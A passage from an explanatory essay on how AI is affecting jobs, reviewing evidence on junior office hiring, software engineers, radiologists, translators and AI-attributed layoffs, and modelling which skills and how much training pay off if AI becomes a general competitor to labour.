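
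Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and complements knowledge gained through practice. But experience may offer less protection in occupations with few graduates, where the gap between more and less AI-exposed work extends to workers of about 30.

### Whether AI caused the gap

Several other things happened to young office workers at about the same time. The US central bank raised interest rates sharply from March 2022, technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work made it harder to train beginners. The researchers tested some of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using a longer series that starts in 2018:

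| Adjustment | Employment growth at ages 22–25, most exposed relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap and remote work explains a little, but education may explain half of it. It is hard to say whether adjusting for education is right. If the pandemic damaged students' education, or employers wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, the adjustment correctly removes that effect. But if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

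The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations grew much faster than in other occupations early in the pandemic and had returned to its earlier relative level by November 2022. It then fell about 17 points further, so the recent decline is more than the end of a boom. But AI in 2022 could do very little of anyone's job. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of adjustments, and other causes probably explain the earlier ones.

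ADP's clients aren't typical of the whole economy either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources show similar gaps, both above 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health care and public administration. The result is therefore more relevant to someone who hopes to join a consultancy than to a future teacher or nurse.

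AI has probably contributed to the fall in junior hiring since 2024, because the gap kept growing after interest rates peaked and is concentrated where people hand tasks over to AI. But the whole gap is 19%, and AI could account for much less than that.

### Studies that find little effect

The Budget Lab at Yale looks at the whole labour market instead of one age group. Its researchers reasoned that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would work in the occupations most at risk. They tracked the mix of occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's launch and found broad stability, according to their article for Brookings. Nolan (2025) quotes their conclusion of no "discernible disruption". Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that a later update also found neither unusual movement between occupations nor longer spells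 of unemployment in exposed work.

The Yale and Stanford findings can both be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the ADP data in November 2022, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% amounts to about 0.5% of all jobs (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.005). That would barely show in the national mix of occupations, even though it could ruin the plans of many graduates.

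Unemployment figures are consistent with Yale's. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), uses the government's monthly household survey. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. These similar increases suggest that the labour market has weakened generally, not that AI is putting large numbers of people out of work.

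But the comparison can miss people who never entered the occupation. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a computer science graduate who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. If the graduate takes a job in a café, they count as an employed café worker. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

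Studies of firms and workers that use AI also find small effects. SIEPR cites a large Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to data on their employers. AI changed how people spent their time at work, but not their employment, hours or earnings. In US Census data, only 5% of firms report any effect on employment, and as many report gains as losses. Another study finds that firms' employment grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI, though firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy it.

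AI can make beginners more productive and still reduce demand for them, so the Stanford result is compatible with experiments showing that AI often helps beginners the most. In one call centre, an AI assistant helped novice and less skilled workers resolve 30% more issues an hour but didn't speed up the best workers. If customers bring the same number of problems as before, a team of novices who are 30% faster needs 23% fewer hours (1 / 1.3 ≈ 0.77), and the firm can stop replacing those who leave. ADP's figures for customer service representatives fit this explanation, since they show clear falls in employment among the youngest workers.

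### Software engineers

Software engineering is the best test so far, because AI is very good at coding and engineers have adopted it quickly. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto examined occupations in which programming is an important skill. To remove the effect of a general slump in technology firms, they calculated how many coders there would be if coders had stayed the same proportion of each industry's workforce as it grew or shrank. Coder employment is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT. Over three years, that means about 9% fewer jobs than the old trend would have produced.

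Most of the harm has been to junior workers. Seldo (2026), in *A proposal*, reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since its peak in late 2022, while the Stanford Digital Economy Lab shows growth among developers over about 35. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, finds that US software postings rose by almost 15% between February 2025 and mid-2026, while all postings fell by 7%. Even so, software postings remained 27.5% below their level before the pandemic. Advertised software jobs are also split by seniority. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in postings in the year to May 2026, and in early 2026 only 4.5% of software postings were for entry-level roles, compared with 69.3% for senior ones (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026).

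The recovery may already have ended. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) reported in November that demand for engineers at technology companies had stalled, while product managers, who decide what a company should build, were doing well. Seldo reports that Anthropic, which uses coding agents more than almost any other employer, has cut the junior share of its engineering hires from 27% to 9% since 2025.

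Two mechanisms described earlier seem to apply here. First, demand for software is elastic, and TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that cheaper software has therefore historically meant more developers. Second, AI has taken over the tasks that beginners could do, which leaves harder ones. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, a 2026 essay from Narayanan's AI as Normal Technology project, supports his point that coding was only part of the job. It cites a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased the amount of code written eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%.

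The evidence is not enough to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it is capable enough, although the essay also claims that it is. Under both assumptions, senior engineers will keep their jobs as long as people still have to decide what to build and answer for the result. The essay argues that better AI alone won't change this, partly because society can insist that a person remains accountable. Senior engineers' success so far shows that AI can't yet replace them, but not whether a much better system could.

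### Radiologists and translators

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan said in his talk *What will be left for us to work on?* that radiologists' employment has grown in the ten years since, even though they have adopted AI enthusiastically. His main explanation is elastic demand, meaning that doctors order more scans when each one becomes faster and cheaper to read.

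Radiology also illustrates the difference between a task and a job. Hinton's forecast was about reading images, but radiologists also advise other doctors, choose which scans to do and carry out some procedures. An ageing population would probably have needed more scans even without AI, so not all the growth is due to lower costs. A student who abandoned radiology in 2016 on Hinton's advice made an expensive mistake. But the case is weaker evidence about the prospects of someone starting today, because the AI tools of the past decade were mostly narrow, each looking for particular conditions.

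Translators are a harder test because AI can produce their whole product. Narayanan says that machine translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago, yet the number of translators has remained roughly stable, and official projections show it staying that way. He points out that there is almost no limit to what people could translate, or into how many languages. If employment is stable while each text takes less work, customers must be buying enough extra translation to make up the difference, as in the example with an elasticity of 1.

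Translators' jobs could get worse while the number of translators stays stable. US statistics count translators together with interpreters, whose spoken work in hospitals and courts is harder to automate. Many translators are freelancers, who may stay in the occupation but work fewer hours for lower fees. If AI writes the first draft, a translator's main task becomes correcting it. More people may be able to do that than could translate the text from scratch, which would push pay down even if nobody lost their job. For anyone considering translation, fees per hour are therefore a more useful measure than the number of translators.

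### The national picture in late 2026

National figures show little sign that AI is replacing labour on a large scale. HRD America reported that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000. People with jobs are comfortable in such a market, but finding a first job is hard.

Productivity data also show little sign that firms are producing the same output with far fewer people, which would make output per hour rise unusually fast. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. AI's effect on productivity may come late, as electricity's did. Computers were common in offices by the 1980s, but SIEPR notes that the economic gains weren't measurable until the late 1990s.

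The labour share looks more worrying. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, International Business Times reported, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. If AI is a general competitor for human labour, we would expect the share to fall. But it had already been falling for two decades before people began using AI chatbots, and this measure leaves out what self-employed people earn. The evidence would be stronger if the fall became much faster and was largest in the industries that use the most AI.

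#### Layoffs that firms blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune. That is about 5,000 a month, while employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The bank also estimates that construction tied to data centres has 319,000 more jobs than its trend would predict, but few laid-off graphic designers can move straight into electrical work.

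Even the small number is doubtful, because companies have reasons to blame AI. Investors may prefer to hear that a firm is becoming more efficient than that it hired too many people or ran short of money. In one survey cited by *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, 59% of US hiring managers admitted that they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble. The essay examines several well-known cases:

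- Block, a payments company, said AI allowed smaller teams when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026. Its workforce had more than tripled during the pandemic and it was under heavy financial pressure.
- Snap, which owns Snapchat, mainly cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April. An activist investor had been demanding lower costs, and many of the cuts fell on one division instead of on programmers across the company.
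- Intuit, a maker of accounting software, cut 3,000 jobs in May while announcing deals with AI companies. Journalists connected the two, but its chief executive said the cuts had nothing to do with AI.

New York State asks firms that report mass layoffs to say whether AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed reports in the first year, and none said it was. By late May 2026 one had, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. These figures may be too low, since a company gains nothing by naming AI and may fear bad publicity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite some evidence of displacement, from a California study that found suggestive signs of more layoffs among graduates in occupations exposed to AI.

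Some firms dismiss people because of what they expect AI to do. In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they had put to use. Those expectations are often too high. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two McKinsey surveys. In the first, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and in the next, 14% said it had. Workers can therefore lose their jobs because their employer believes the general-competitor assumption, whether or not it is true, and some of those jobs may come back when the software does less than expected.

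Layoffs would be a poor measure of AI's effect even if companies were completely honest, because a firm can shrink without dismissing anyone if it stops hiring. Dismissing people is expensive, and the firm loses staff who know how it works. A graduate would learn more from how many beginners an employer hired this year than from its announcements about AI.

### What would tell the two assumptions apart

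Both assumptions predict losses among beginners, so those losses can't show which one is right. They differ on the work that remains. If some essential work will always need people, it should become more valuable as AI takes over the rest, but if AI is learning that work too, the people who do it should eventually lose their advantage.

| What to watch | If essential work stays human | If AI is taking over that work too | Evidence so far |
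|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of senior staff in exposed occupations | Holds up or rises | Falls while output grows | Little change in base pay relative to other occupations |
| Extra pay in newly created jobs | Lasts for years | Disappears soon after each kind of job appears | The best data end in 2023 |
| Hiring of experienced people | Holds up | Falls, as junior hiring did | Senior postings up 14.7% in the year to May 2026 |
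| Jobs in which AI mainly helps people | Keep growing | Start to shrink | Employment flat or rising |

No single row would be conclusive, because a recession can reduce senior pay and a fashionable new job can lose its extra pay when many people train for it. But if pay fell both for senior staff and in newly created work while the economy was growing quickly, that would be strong evidence that displaced workers were running out of better work to move into.

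Even that combination would not be conclusive, because the early years of Korinek and Suh's scenario in which wages collapse and later recover would look much like the arrival of a general competitor. Ten years of rising senior salaries would also be weak evidence about the following ten, since pay may be highest just before full automation.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab already sees faint signs of the same pattern among workers up to 34. Employment at those ages can fall even if AI never learns to do older workers' jobs, because firms that hired few 23-year-olds in 2023 will have fewer 27-year-olds in 2027. The hiring and pay of experienced people who change employers show more clearly than the number employed at each age whether AI is replacing experienced workers.

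If pay fell as compute got cheaper, as it does in Restrepo's model, that would be another sign that AI is a general competitor. Under the limited-technology assumption, cheaper compute should instead raise pay for the tasks still left to people. Researchers could test this one occupation at a time, starting with customer service and routine programming, long before any effect showed up in national statistics.

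## How particular skills and careers fare under each assumption

So far, AI seems to have hurt beginners in office occupations the most, while most experienced workers have kept their pay. Someone deciding what to learn needs to know which skills will stay useful as AI improves. 80,000 Hours offers four tests and suggests looking for skills that pass at least two:

- The skill is hard for AI, because there is little data to learn it from, success takes a long time to show, or people want a human to do the work.
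- Firms need the skill in order to deploy AI.
- People would buy much more of what the skill produces if the price fell.
- The skill is hard for other people to learn.

A maker of bespoke suits in Naples passes the first test, but better AI doesn't make tailors more useful, so 80,000 Hours expects their pay to keep up with other incomes without overtaking them. Waiters in expensive restaurants should have plenty of work, since people eat out more as they get richer, but their pay can't rise far because newcomers can learn the job quickly.

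The tests assume that AI leaves some work for people. If AI becomes a general competitor, a shortage of training data only delays it, and firms no longer need people to deploy AI because AI can direct, check and repair other AI. Growing demand doesn't help workers if AI can supply the extra output. Having a skill that people find difficult doesn't protect them either, since a company can copy a trained model almost instantly. Workers are protected only where customers want a human, which is one part of the first test. For example, if parents insist on human tutors, tutors still gain when families buy more tuition, and exceptional tutors still earn more than average ones.

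Some of the examples behind this advice are out of date. In 2025, an 80,000 Hours guide said that AI played the video game Pokémon worse than most seven-year-olds, could only do coding tasks that take a person about an hour, and couldn't get a set of shelves installed in an office. Models have since finished Pokémon games, and the best can do coding tasks that take a person about a working week. A person still has to put up the shelves, but people now give agents jobs like finding a fitter and agreeing a date. The guide also said AI wasn't great at new conceptual insights, which is no longer true in mathematics. Its more general claim that AI struggles where success is slow or hard to measure has held up better. People who chose a skill because AI couldn't do it in 2025 have reason to check again with a current model.

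### Coding and technical execution

Coding fails the first test more clearly than almost any other well-paid skill, so coders' prospects depend on the rest of their work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan divides software engineering into three layers. Engineers decide what to build by talking to customers, writing a specification and planning. They execute the plan by writing and debugging code. Then they deliver the product, which means testing it, fitting it into customers' systems, maintaining it and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. AI is shrinking the coding layer, while the other two may be growing.

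More than twenty years ago, employers' demand for programmers, who mainly write code, began to diverge from demand for software engineers, who work in all three layers. Narayanan expects the same split in more and more fields. He also predicts that effort will move from building systems to evaluating them, because AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer. Each time AI gains a new ability, someone has to find out whether it works well enough for a court or a newsroom. He compares the change to the arrival of engines in ships. Rowers used to steer as they rowed, but modern ships have specialists who decide where to go and how to get there.

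The comparison is little help in predicting the number of jobs, since one engine replaces many rowers and a ship needs only a small crew to navigate. If AI is a limited technology, employment depends on how much more software people want. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) used the model GPT-5.4 to estimate how demand in more than 900 US occupations would respond to lower prices. Demand for software developers was among the most responsive, though these are the model's guesses, not measurements. The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, interviewed by Barber in *SWE/CS career guide*, is moderately optimistic about software careers for flexible people, but thinks the industry could employ half as many workers by the mid-2030s.

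80,000 Hours suggests that spending one or two months learning to code could be worth more than before, because AI lets beginners build useful things quickly, but that spending years on it could be worth less. Under the general-competitor assumption, AI takes over execution first, then deciding and delivering, so even engineers who have moved into those two layers only delay being replaced.

### Directing and checking AI agents

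80,000 Hours' main practical advice is to learn to use AI to solve real problems. This includes choosing the problem, writing clear instructions, designing groups of AI agents that catch each other's errors, and taking responsibility for the result. There is some evidence that good managers of people are also better at managing AI.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, explains why human checking could become the scarce input. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as compute and data grow, but the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly, because checking takes an experienced person's time and some mistakes take years to appear. If an agent writes a report for $1 and an expert charges $100 to check it, making the agent free would cut the total cost by only about 1%, while halving the checking time would cut it by almost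 half. Firms would then pay well for people who could check reliably.

But the paper also gives several reasons to doubt that checking will provide many secure jobs. If a firm doesn't have to pay for the harm its AI causes, it can save money by not checking, so demand for checkers depends on courts, insurers and customers. Each correction an expert makes can become training data for the system that replaces the expert, which the paper calls the "codifier's curse". As AI improves, finding its mistakes takes more and more expertise, until only a small global elite can do the work. And when firms stop hiring beginners, fewer people get the experience they would need to become checkers, which may raise the pay of today's experts but doesn't help graduates who want to join them.

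The paper warns against using AI to check AI, because similar models tend to miss the same mistakes. This is a problem now but may not be permanent. Developers could train checkers differently from the systems they check, and computers can already verify mathematical proofs. If AI became as good at checking as the best people, human checking would add cost without adding much safety.

This has already happened in chess. The world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, but for some years a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone. Kasparov promoted this "centaur" chess as a model for work in general. By 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero could beat the best existing chess program after training itself for a day. In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind writes that it is no longer clear a person adds anything to such a team. Chess has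 exact rules and a clear winner, so people may remain useful for much longer in business or medicine. But chess shows that skill at directing AI can be very valuable for some years and then lose all its value. The popular advice holds only while human direction improves the result or someone insists on having a human involved.

Even before then, the skill may not pay well by itself, because many people can learn it. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, told Barber that using AI well takes months of diligent practice. That gives early learners an advantage, but not one that lasts for most of a career. Jacob Buckman, an AI researcher, made a similar point about entrepreneurs. The automatic loom made it much easier to be a weaver, he said, but "that wasn't good for the weavers". Someone who also knows how a hospital or a building site works will be harder to replace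 than someone who only knows how to instruct an agent.

### Management, strategy and "messy jobs"

In Silicon Continent's *A New Year’s letter to a young person*, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, advises readers to "take the messy job" (his authorship is confirmed in Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice*, 2026). He contrasts jobs that consist of one well-defined task, such as filling in tax returns, with jobs that combine many tasks that affect one another.

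Garicano's main example is the head of engineering at a factory, who hires staff, buys machines, decides where to put them and negotiates with workers and bosses. AI might do most of these tasks well separately but still be unable to walk around the factory and persuade a reluctant manager to change a process. In a single-task job, by contrast, pay can rise until AI makes few enough mistakes to work alone, and then pay can collapse, much as in Autor and Thompson's model.

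In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano explains why some tasks are hard to separate. Customers' needs can be unpredictable. A routine helpline call can turn into a delicate complaint, for example, and constant handovers between AI and staff are expensive. Doing one task can make someone better at another, so a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better. It can also be hard to tell whether the AI or the person caused a failure, and clients want to know who to blame.

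Travel agents show what happens when a job's tasks separate easily. Online booking took over the searching and ticketing, and US employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. The remaining agents moved into luxury and complicated trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

Garicano thinks managers are also protected because departments want different things and somebody has to decide who loses. People accept such decisions more readily from someone who has listened to them and whom the firm can sack if things go wrong. An AI agent can't be sued and has no career to lose. Garicano grants that AI could in principle acquire this standing, but the institutions that give it to people, such as company registers and professional licences, took centuries to build.

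The argument is convincing for existing organisations, but much of the mess comes from having many human employees. A firm with few staff has fewer conflicts to settle. In his own letter, Garicano praises Base44, a software company that Maor Shlomo founded with about $15,000 and no employees, and sold for $80 million. If firms like that replace larger ones, there will be fewer management jobs, however hard management is for AI. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026) summarises a talk in which Garicano said the real threat to workers is that tasks will become easier to separate. AI would then do more of them, leaving a simpler job that many people could do, which would lower pay.

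If AI is a limited technology, management and strategy are among the best skills to have, because AI gives each good decision a larger effect. If it becomes a general competitor, people will hold management and strategy jobs only where owners or staff want a human in charge, or the law requires one. A company might keep a human chief executive for one of these reasons, but it wouldn't need ten layers of human managers.

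### Deep expertise

80,000 Hours expects true expertise to be among the last things AI automates and thinks experts will have to oversee AI in the meantime. But it warns that the standard for being useful will keep rising, so it recommends this path only to people who can reach the front of a field quickly and stay there. Garicano also advises deep knowledge, because he thinks fewer and fewer people will be good enough to add anything.

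The speed of feedback may matter as much as the difficulty of the subject. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* contrasts a junior analyst's market research, which others can check almost at once, with a venture capitalist's choice of start-ups, which may take ten years to prove right or wrong. AI should take longer to learn the second kind of judgement, but people also take longer to learn it, and employers struggle to distinguish experts from people who have been lucky when results are so slow. A young person might do better in a field such as medicine, where some results appear within days and others take years.

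Expert work, like other work that AI can do only late in its development, could pay best just before AI can do it. Under the general-competitor assumption, experts would then lose more than anyone else, except those whose expertise people want from a human, such as famous teachers.

### Skilled trades

Robots lag behind software, and the work of plumbers and electricians is especially hard to automate because every building is different. Even if robots suddenly worked well, doing all physical jobs would take about a billion of them, according to an estimate by 80,000 Hours, and factories make only millions.

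If AI is a limited technology, the trades could do very well. 80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI estimate that people can do about a third of work tasks remotely. If AI did all of those tasks, total output might grow two- to tenfold, and wages for the remaining tasks would probably grow by a similar factor. The largest gains should go to the trades that displaced office workers would take longest to learn.

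80,000 Hours doesn't recommend retraining as a plumber, because pay starts lower than in many office jobs and plumbing does badly on the other three tests. It is keener on electricians who specialise in data centres, since AI companies need them and they are hard to replace. Electricians in Virginia, where many data centres are, earn 37% more than the national average. Some of that premium may reflect high living costs near Washington, and it could disappear if companies stopped building data centres.

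Under the general-competitor assumption, robots eventually do tradespeople's work too. But physical work probably takes more compute than office work, so tradespeople's pay would have a higher cap and reach it later. A sudden advance in robotics would remove most of this advantage.

### Care, teaching and performance

Electricians have work because robots can't yet rewire a house, whereas priests have work because their congregations want a human. The test is whether customers would still choose a person if a machine did the job equally well for less money. Many jobs are a mixture. A nurse lifts patients, which a robot might learn to do, and also comforts them, which some patients may always want from a person.

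Susskind suggests several reasons for preferring a person to a machine. People admire a painting partly because somebody made it, enjoy watching others push their limits, and want empathy from someone who can feel it. Computers have played chess better than the best humans for decades, yet the game became more popular than at any time since the 1972 world championship.

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when there were many. For prints made with AI, the difference was 21%, apparently because buyers assumed that AI could always produce more. Imas also points to Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with more automation and fewer staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

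These preferences may be weaker when the human option costs much more. 80,000 Hours observes that most people would like live musicians at a wedding, but most couples play recordings because they are cheaper and more convenient. Therapy is now a popular use of AI, although experts once expected social skills to resist automation. Children who grow up with AI tutors may care less than their parents about having a human one.

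If AI is a limited technology, care and teaching should remain secure but may not bring large pay rises, and better tools could reduce the number of jobs. Richmond estimates the elasticity of demand for teachers at 0.3 to 0.45. At 0.4, halving the human time in each lesson would cut teaching jobs by about a third, although schools might choose smaller classes instead. OpenAI is more optimistic about private tutors, counsellors and financial advisers, because many people who want their services can't afford them. Under the general-competitor assumption, this group has the best prospects, because it depends least on AI being unable to do the work.

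### Licensed roles that carry legal responsibility

The law requires a person to do some jobs even where customers would accept a machine. Court reporting, which involves writing down what people say at trials, is among the occupations most exposed to AI. Yet in most US jurisdictions a person must certify each transcript, according to Richmond. Garicano mentions notaries in continental Europe, whose work depends on a legal rule and a powerful lobby.

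Accountants benefit from a similar requirement. A 2013 study put the chance that computers would automate accounting and auditing at 94%. The United States now has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and official projections show their number growing 5% by 2034, while the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks falls 6%. Garicano attributes the difference partly to the accountant's signature, which banks and regulators rely on.

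However, a profession can shrink even if someone must sign off on the work. If AI lets one lawyer handle five times as many cases and demand only doubles, the profession needs 60% fewer lawyers. Legal responsibility also doesn't always require a professional. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that companies will sell guarantees for AI's work. A patient who could claim compensation from a large insurer might not mind that no doctor had signed.

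Licences could protect pay even if AI becomes a general competitor, because they limit who can compete for the work. That protection would last only while voters accepted the cost. If AI gave better legal advice for almost nothing, a law reserving that advice for lawyers would be hard to defend. Reserving work for humans might be easier to defend for decisions such as criminal sentencing, which people may think a human ought to make (Susskind's "moral limits").

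### General learning and social skills

While automation is partial, learning quickly helps people move to the work that remains. AI tutors make learning faster for everyone, though, so some of this advantage will disappear as more people use them. If AI can eventually do every task, fast learners will have fewer jobs to move to.

Social skills look more durable. According to 80,000 Hours, the economist David Deming found that US jobs requiring both technical and social skills have grown more than jobs requiring only one of them. Small teams that manage many AI agents will also have to coordinate well. If AI becomes a general competitor, social skills will be useful in the work that customers want people to do.

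| Skill or career | If AI is a limited technology | If AI becomes a general competitor | What would undermine it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and technical execution | Low value alone, useful with knowledge of customers | Among the first to lose its value | Software demand stops growing |
| Directing and checking AI | High, especially with knowledge of a field | Lost once human checking adds nothing | AI checks AI well, or firms stop checking |
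| Management and strategy | High | A few posts where people want a human in charge | Firms with very few employees |
| Deep expertise | Very high for the best | Lost late, with a large fall in pay | AI learns from experts' corrections |
| Skilled trades | High, especially in specialisms | Lost later than most office work | Cheap, reliable robots |
| Care, teaching, performance | Steady | Best prospects, but uncertain pay | Customers get used to AI |
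| Licensed roles | Fairly high, perhaps with fewer posts | Lasts as long as the law does | Legal reform, or insurers that cover AI |
| Learning and social skills | High in almost any job | Social skills last longer | AI tutoring makes fast learning common |

### How many people could do work that customers want from a human

Imas calls the part of the economy where customers value human involvement the "relational sector". He includes education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services, and estimates that the sector employs nearly 50 million people in the United States, about a third of the country's jobs. The figure overstates today's demand for human contact, since many of these people have their jobs partly because machines can't do them. Going by this estimate, though, the sector would have to roughly triple to employ everyone.

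Care and teaching could employ many more people than performance, because a carer can look after only a few people at a time, while one singer can entertain millions through recordings. Imas says workers wouldn't need to be Picasso, only to make customers feel that someone made the product for them.

He expects spending on such services to grow because people buy different things as they get richer. The richest fifth of US households spend 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much larger for dining out, entertainment and education. Restrepo is less optimistic because demand for such supplementary work can stay fixed in his model. Wages in that model stop rising with economic growth (Fortune, 2026).

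Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, doubts that today's rich are a good guide to future spending. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he imagined a medieval Mongolian predicting that once people had enough horses, yurts and yogurt, they would spend all their money on singers. But people invented new things to buy, and the share of spending on singers remained negligible. AI should speed up such inventions. Imas accepts that workers' share of income may fall, and says economists lack the most important data, on how much extra people would pay to keep a human involved in each service.

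Some arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose that pay in human-provided services is 20% of national income today and that the number of people doing this work triples. Average pay, as a multiple of today's, is then

pay = (new share of income / 20%) × growth in national income / 3

| Share of national income paid to these workers | Income grows 3-fold | Income grows 10-fold | Income grows 30-fold |
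|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

If the share falls to 5%, national income must grow 12-fold before average pay returns to its old level. That takes about 11 years if the economy grows by 25% a year, but about 100 years at 2.5%. So human-provided services could support good wages for most people if AI makes the economy grow extremely fast, but probably not if it replaces workers without much growth.

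Pay would also depend on who had money to spend. Patel pointed out that people who provide services to each other also buy goods from the automated economy, so part of their income keeps going to its owners. That money returns to them only if the owners buy human services, or if governments tax the owners and pay for teachers, nurses and carers.

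## When long training still pays

Many of the skills that look most valuable take years to learn, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. A student can therefore pick the right skill and still finish too late to profit from it. Economists treat a degree or apprenticeship as an investment, in which the student pays fees and gives up wages now in return for higher pay later. AI adds the risk that the higher pay will end before it has covered the fees and lost wages.

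### What a premium is worth if it may end

The premium is the difference between what someone earns after training and what the same person would have earned without it. Suppose training lasts n years and then brings a premium of P a year for m years. Money that arrives later is worth less now, so the calculation reduces it by a discount rate r for each year of waiting. Let h be the chance each year that AI removes the premium for good. The present value of the premium is then

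value = P × (q^(n+1) + q^(n+2) + … + q^(n+m)), where q = (1 − h) / (1 + r)

The risk starts on the day the student enrols, because AI could remove the premium before graduation. If each year of study costs C, including lost wages, the present value of the cost is

cost = C × (1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)^2 + … + 1/(1 + r)^n)

Suppose a four-year degree costs $60,000 a year and then raises earnings by $40,000 a year for 35 years. At a 3% discount rate, the present value of the cost is about $223,000.

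| Yearly chance that AI removes the premium (h) | Value of the premium | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $764,000 | +$541,000 |
| 5% | $323,000 | +$100,000 |
| 7.5% | $224,000 | +$1,000 |
| 10% | $160,000 | −$63,000 |

A yearly risk of 5% removes more than half of the premium's value. The degree breaks even at a yearly risk of about 7.5%.

People can convert a longer-term forecast into a yearly risk. If F is their estimate of the chance that the premium ends within T years, the yearly risk is h = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/T). A 50% chance within 20 years gives 3.4%, and the degree is clearly worth it. A 50% chance within 10 years gives 6.7%, which is close to break-even, and within 5 years it gives 12.9%, which is far too high for the degree to be worth it. The forecast has to be about pay in one occupation, which could fall long before or after AGI arrives.

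With no risk from AI, this degree would pay back its cost about seven years after graduation, or 11 years after enrolment. At an h of 7.5%, the premium has only about a 40% chance of lasting those 11 years. The degree then breaks even on average, but most students would lose money and a lucky minority would gain a lot. Anyone who has to borrow the fees should probably want better odds.

### When a shorter course is better

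To see the effect of training length alone, suppose that each year of study costs $60,000 and adds $10,000 to yearly pay, and that everyone retires 39 years after enrolling.

| Length of course | Yearly premium | Payback period from enrolment, no AI risk | Net value at h = 0% | Net value at h = 5% | Net value at h = 10% | Break-even h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $20,000 | 9 years | +$303,000 | +$77,000 | −$10,000 | 9.2% |
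| 4 years | $40,000 | 11 years | +$541,000 | +$100,000 | −$63,000 | 7.5% |
| 8 years | $80,000 | 16 years | +$842,000 | +$36,000 | −$236,000 | 5.4% |

The eight-year course is best if h is below about 3.5%, the four-year course is best between 3.5% and 6%, and the two-year course is best above 6%. Apprenticeships can pay off at higher risk because apprentices earn while they learn. Someone who gives up $15,000 a year for four years, and then earns $15,000 a year more, breaks even at an h between 10% and 11%.

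The wage premium from a real course isn't proportional to its length. Half a medical degree doesn't bring half a doctor's premium, and a skill that anyone can learn in a few months may bring no premium at all. AI tutors could shorten training, but perhaps in the wrong subjects. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, models a school system that adopts AI wherever it teaches well and ignores AI's later effect on wages. He assumes, partly based on a pilot survey, that the skills AI teaches best tend to be those whose pay it will reduce. If he is right, a course that AI has made much faster may teach skills that will pay less.

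### What the calculation leaves out

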